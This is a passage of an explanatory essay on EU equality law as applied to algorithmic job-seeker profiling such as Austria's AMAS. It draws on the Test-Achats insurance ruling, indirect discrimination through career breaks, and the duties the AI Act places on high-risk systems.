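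Car insurance is a simpler example. Suppose women cause an average of €400 a year in claims and men €600. An insurer that charges each group its average cost is using correct figures, but a careful man pays €200 more than an equally careful woman because other men have more accidents.

On 1 March 2011 the Court declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that the directive aimed at equal treatment and regarded women and men as comparable for this purpose, so an exception with no time limit worked against that aim, even though the data were accurate. Since then, an insurer in the example with equal numbers of female and male customers has had to charge everyone €500, other things being equal. Each woman pays €100 more as a result, so equal treatment doesn't always benefit the group campaigners want to help.

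A job-seeker score with a weight for sex works much like the old insurance premiums in *Test-Achats*. In both, an organisation uses a correct average for women or men to decide what an individual gets, with sex as one factor among several. The comparison has limits, since *Test-Achats* was about an exception in a different directive and did not concern public support. But Directive 2006/54 has no general exception for accurate statistics in hiring or training, so an employment service probably has less room for an accuracy defence than insurers once had.

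### Career breaks as indirect discrimination

After *Test-Achats*, insurers could still use some features that correlate with sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow features that affect risk in their own right, such as the size of a car's engine, even if men tend to buy bigger engines. A career break is similar because it predicts employment for both sexes but is more common among women.

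Equality law treats such features as possible indirect discrimination. A seemingly neutral criterion is indirectly discriminatory if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose a service closes its expensive programmes to anyone who worked less than three quarters of the past four years, and this excludes 30% of women and 15% of men. A court would probably see a disadvantage for women and ask the service to justify the rule.

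Accuracy does count here, because a career break that predicted nothing could not be an appropriate criterion. But the service also has to show that the rule achieves its aim, and the WIFO results would make that hard for most of the Austrian programmes other than training.

The rule must also be necessary, which it isn't if a less harmful one would work as well. Audits can help show whether one would. In the Swiss data, a readable model with five main features predicted long-term unemployment almost as well as one with 57. If an agency can drop the career break with so little loss of accuracy, or ask why the person took it, a court has reason to doubt that the feature was necessary. The same questions apply to an employer who screens out applicants with gaps.

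A woman who challenges a score doesn't have to prove all of this. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the agency or employer. The Dutch equality body applied the same reasoning when it accepted tests of Meta's job advertisements as grounds for presuming discrimination. Getting such facts may be the harder part for a job seeker, since AMS never released most of its weights.

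### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, so it clearly covers software that ranks applicants. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. This may cover a profiling model like AMAS, depending on whether a training place or a wage subsidy counts as an essential service.

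The Act exempts some listed systems that play only a minor part in a decision, but never those that profile people, and it uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The adviser's final say, which kept AMAS from breaching Article 22, would therefore not exempt a similar system from the Act. Such a system could still fall outside the Act, which covers only AI systems, because the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some uses of long-established methods such as logistic regression. An agency that adopted Kopf's idea of using newer methods would find it harder to argue that the Act did not apply.

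The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it and are made aware of the tendency to trust a computer too much. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. An agency that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

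None of these duties bans a weight for sex or sets a maximum gap between women's and men's scores. But they would have produced some of the information outsiders lacked in Austria, such as a documented check of how the model treats mothers.

The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties but gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems they already used. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" for AI, a package of amendments that would postpone the duties for the uses described here to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the package in early 2026, so an agency or employer planning such a system should check the date in the amended text.

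Among other changes to the GDPR, a separate omnibus proposal from the same day would let organisations process sensitive data to develop and run AI systems, according to the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), which had banned AMAS. The authority expected negotiations to take at least two to three years. Allowing this processing would matter more for a feature such as health impairment than for sex, which is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.
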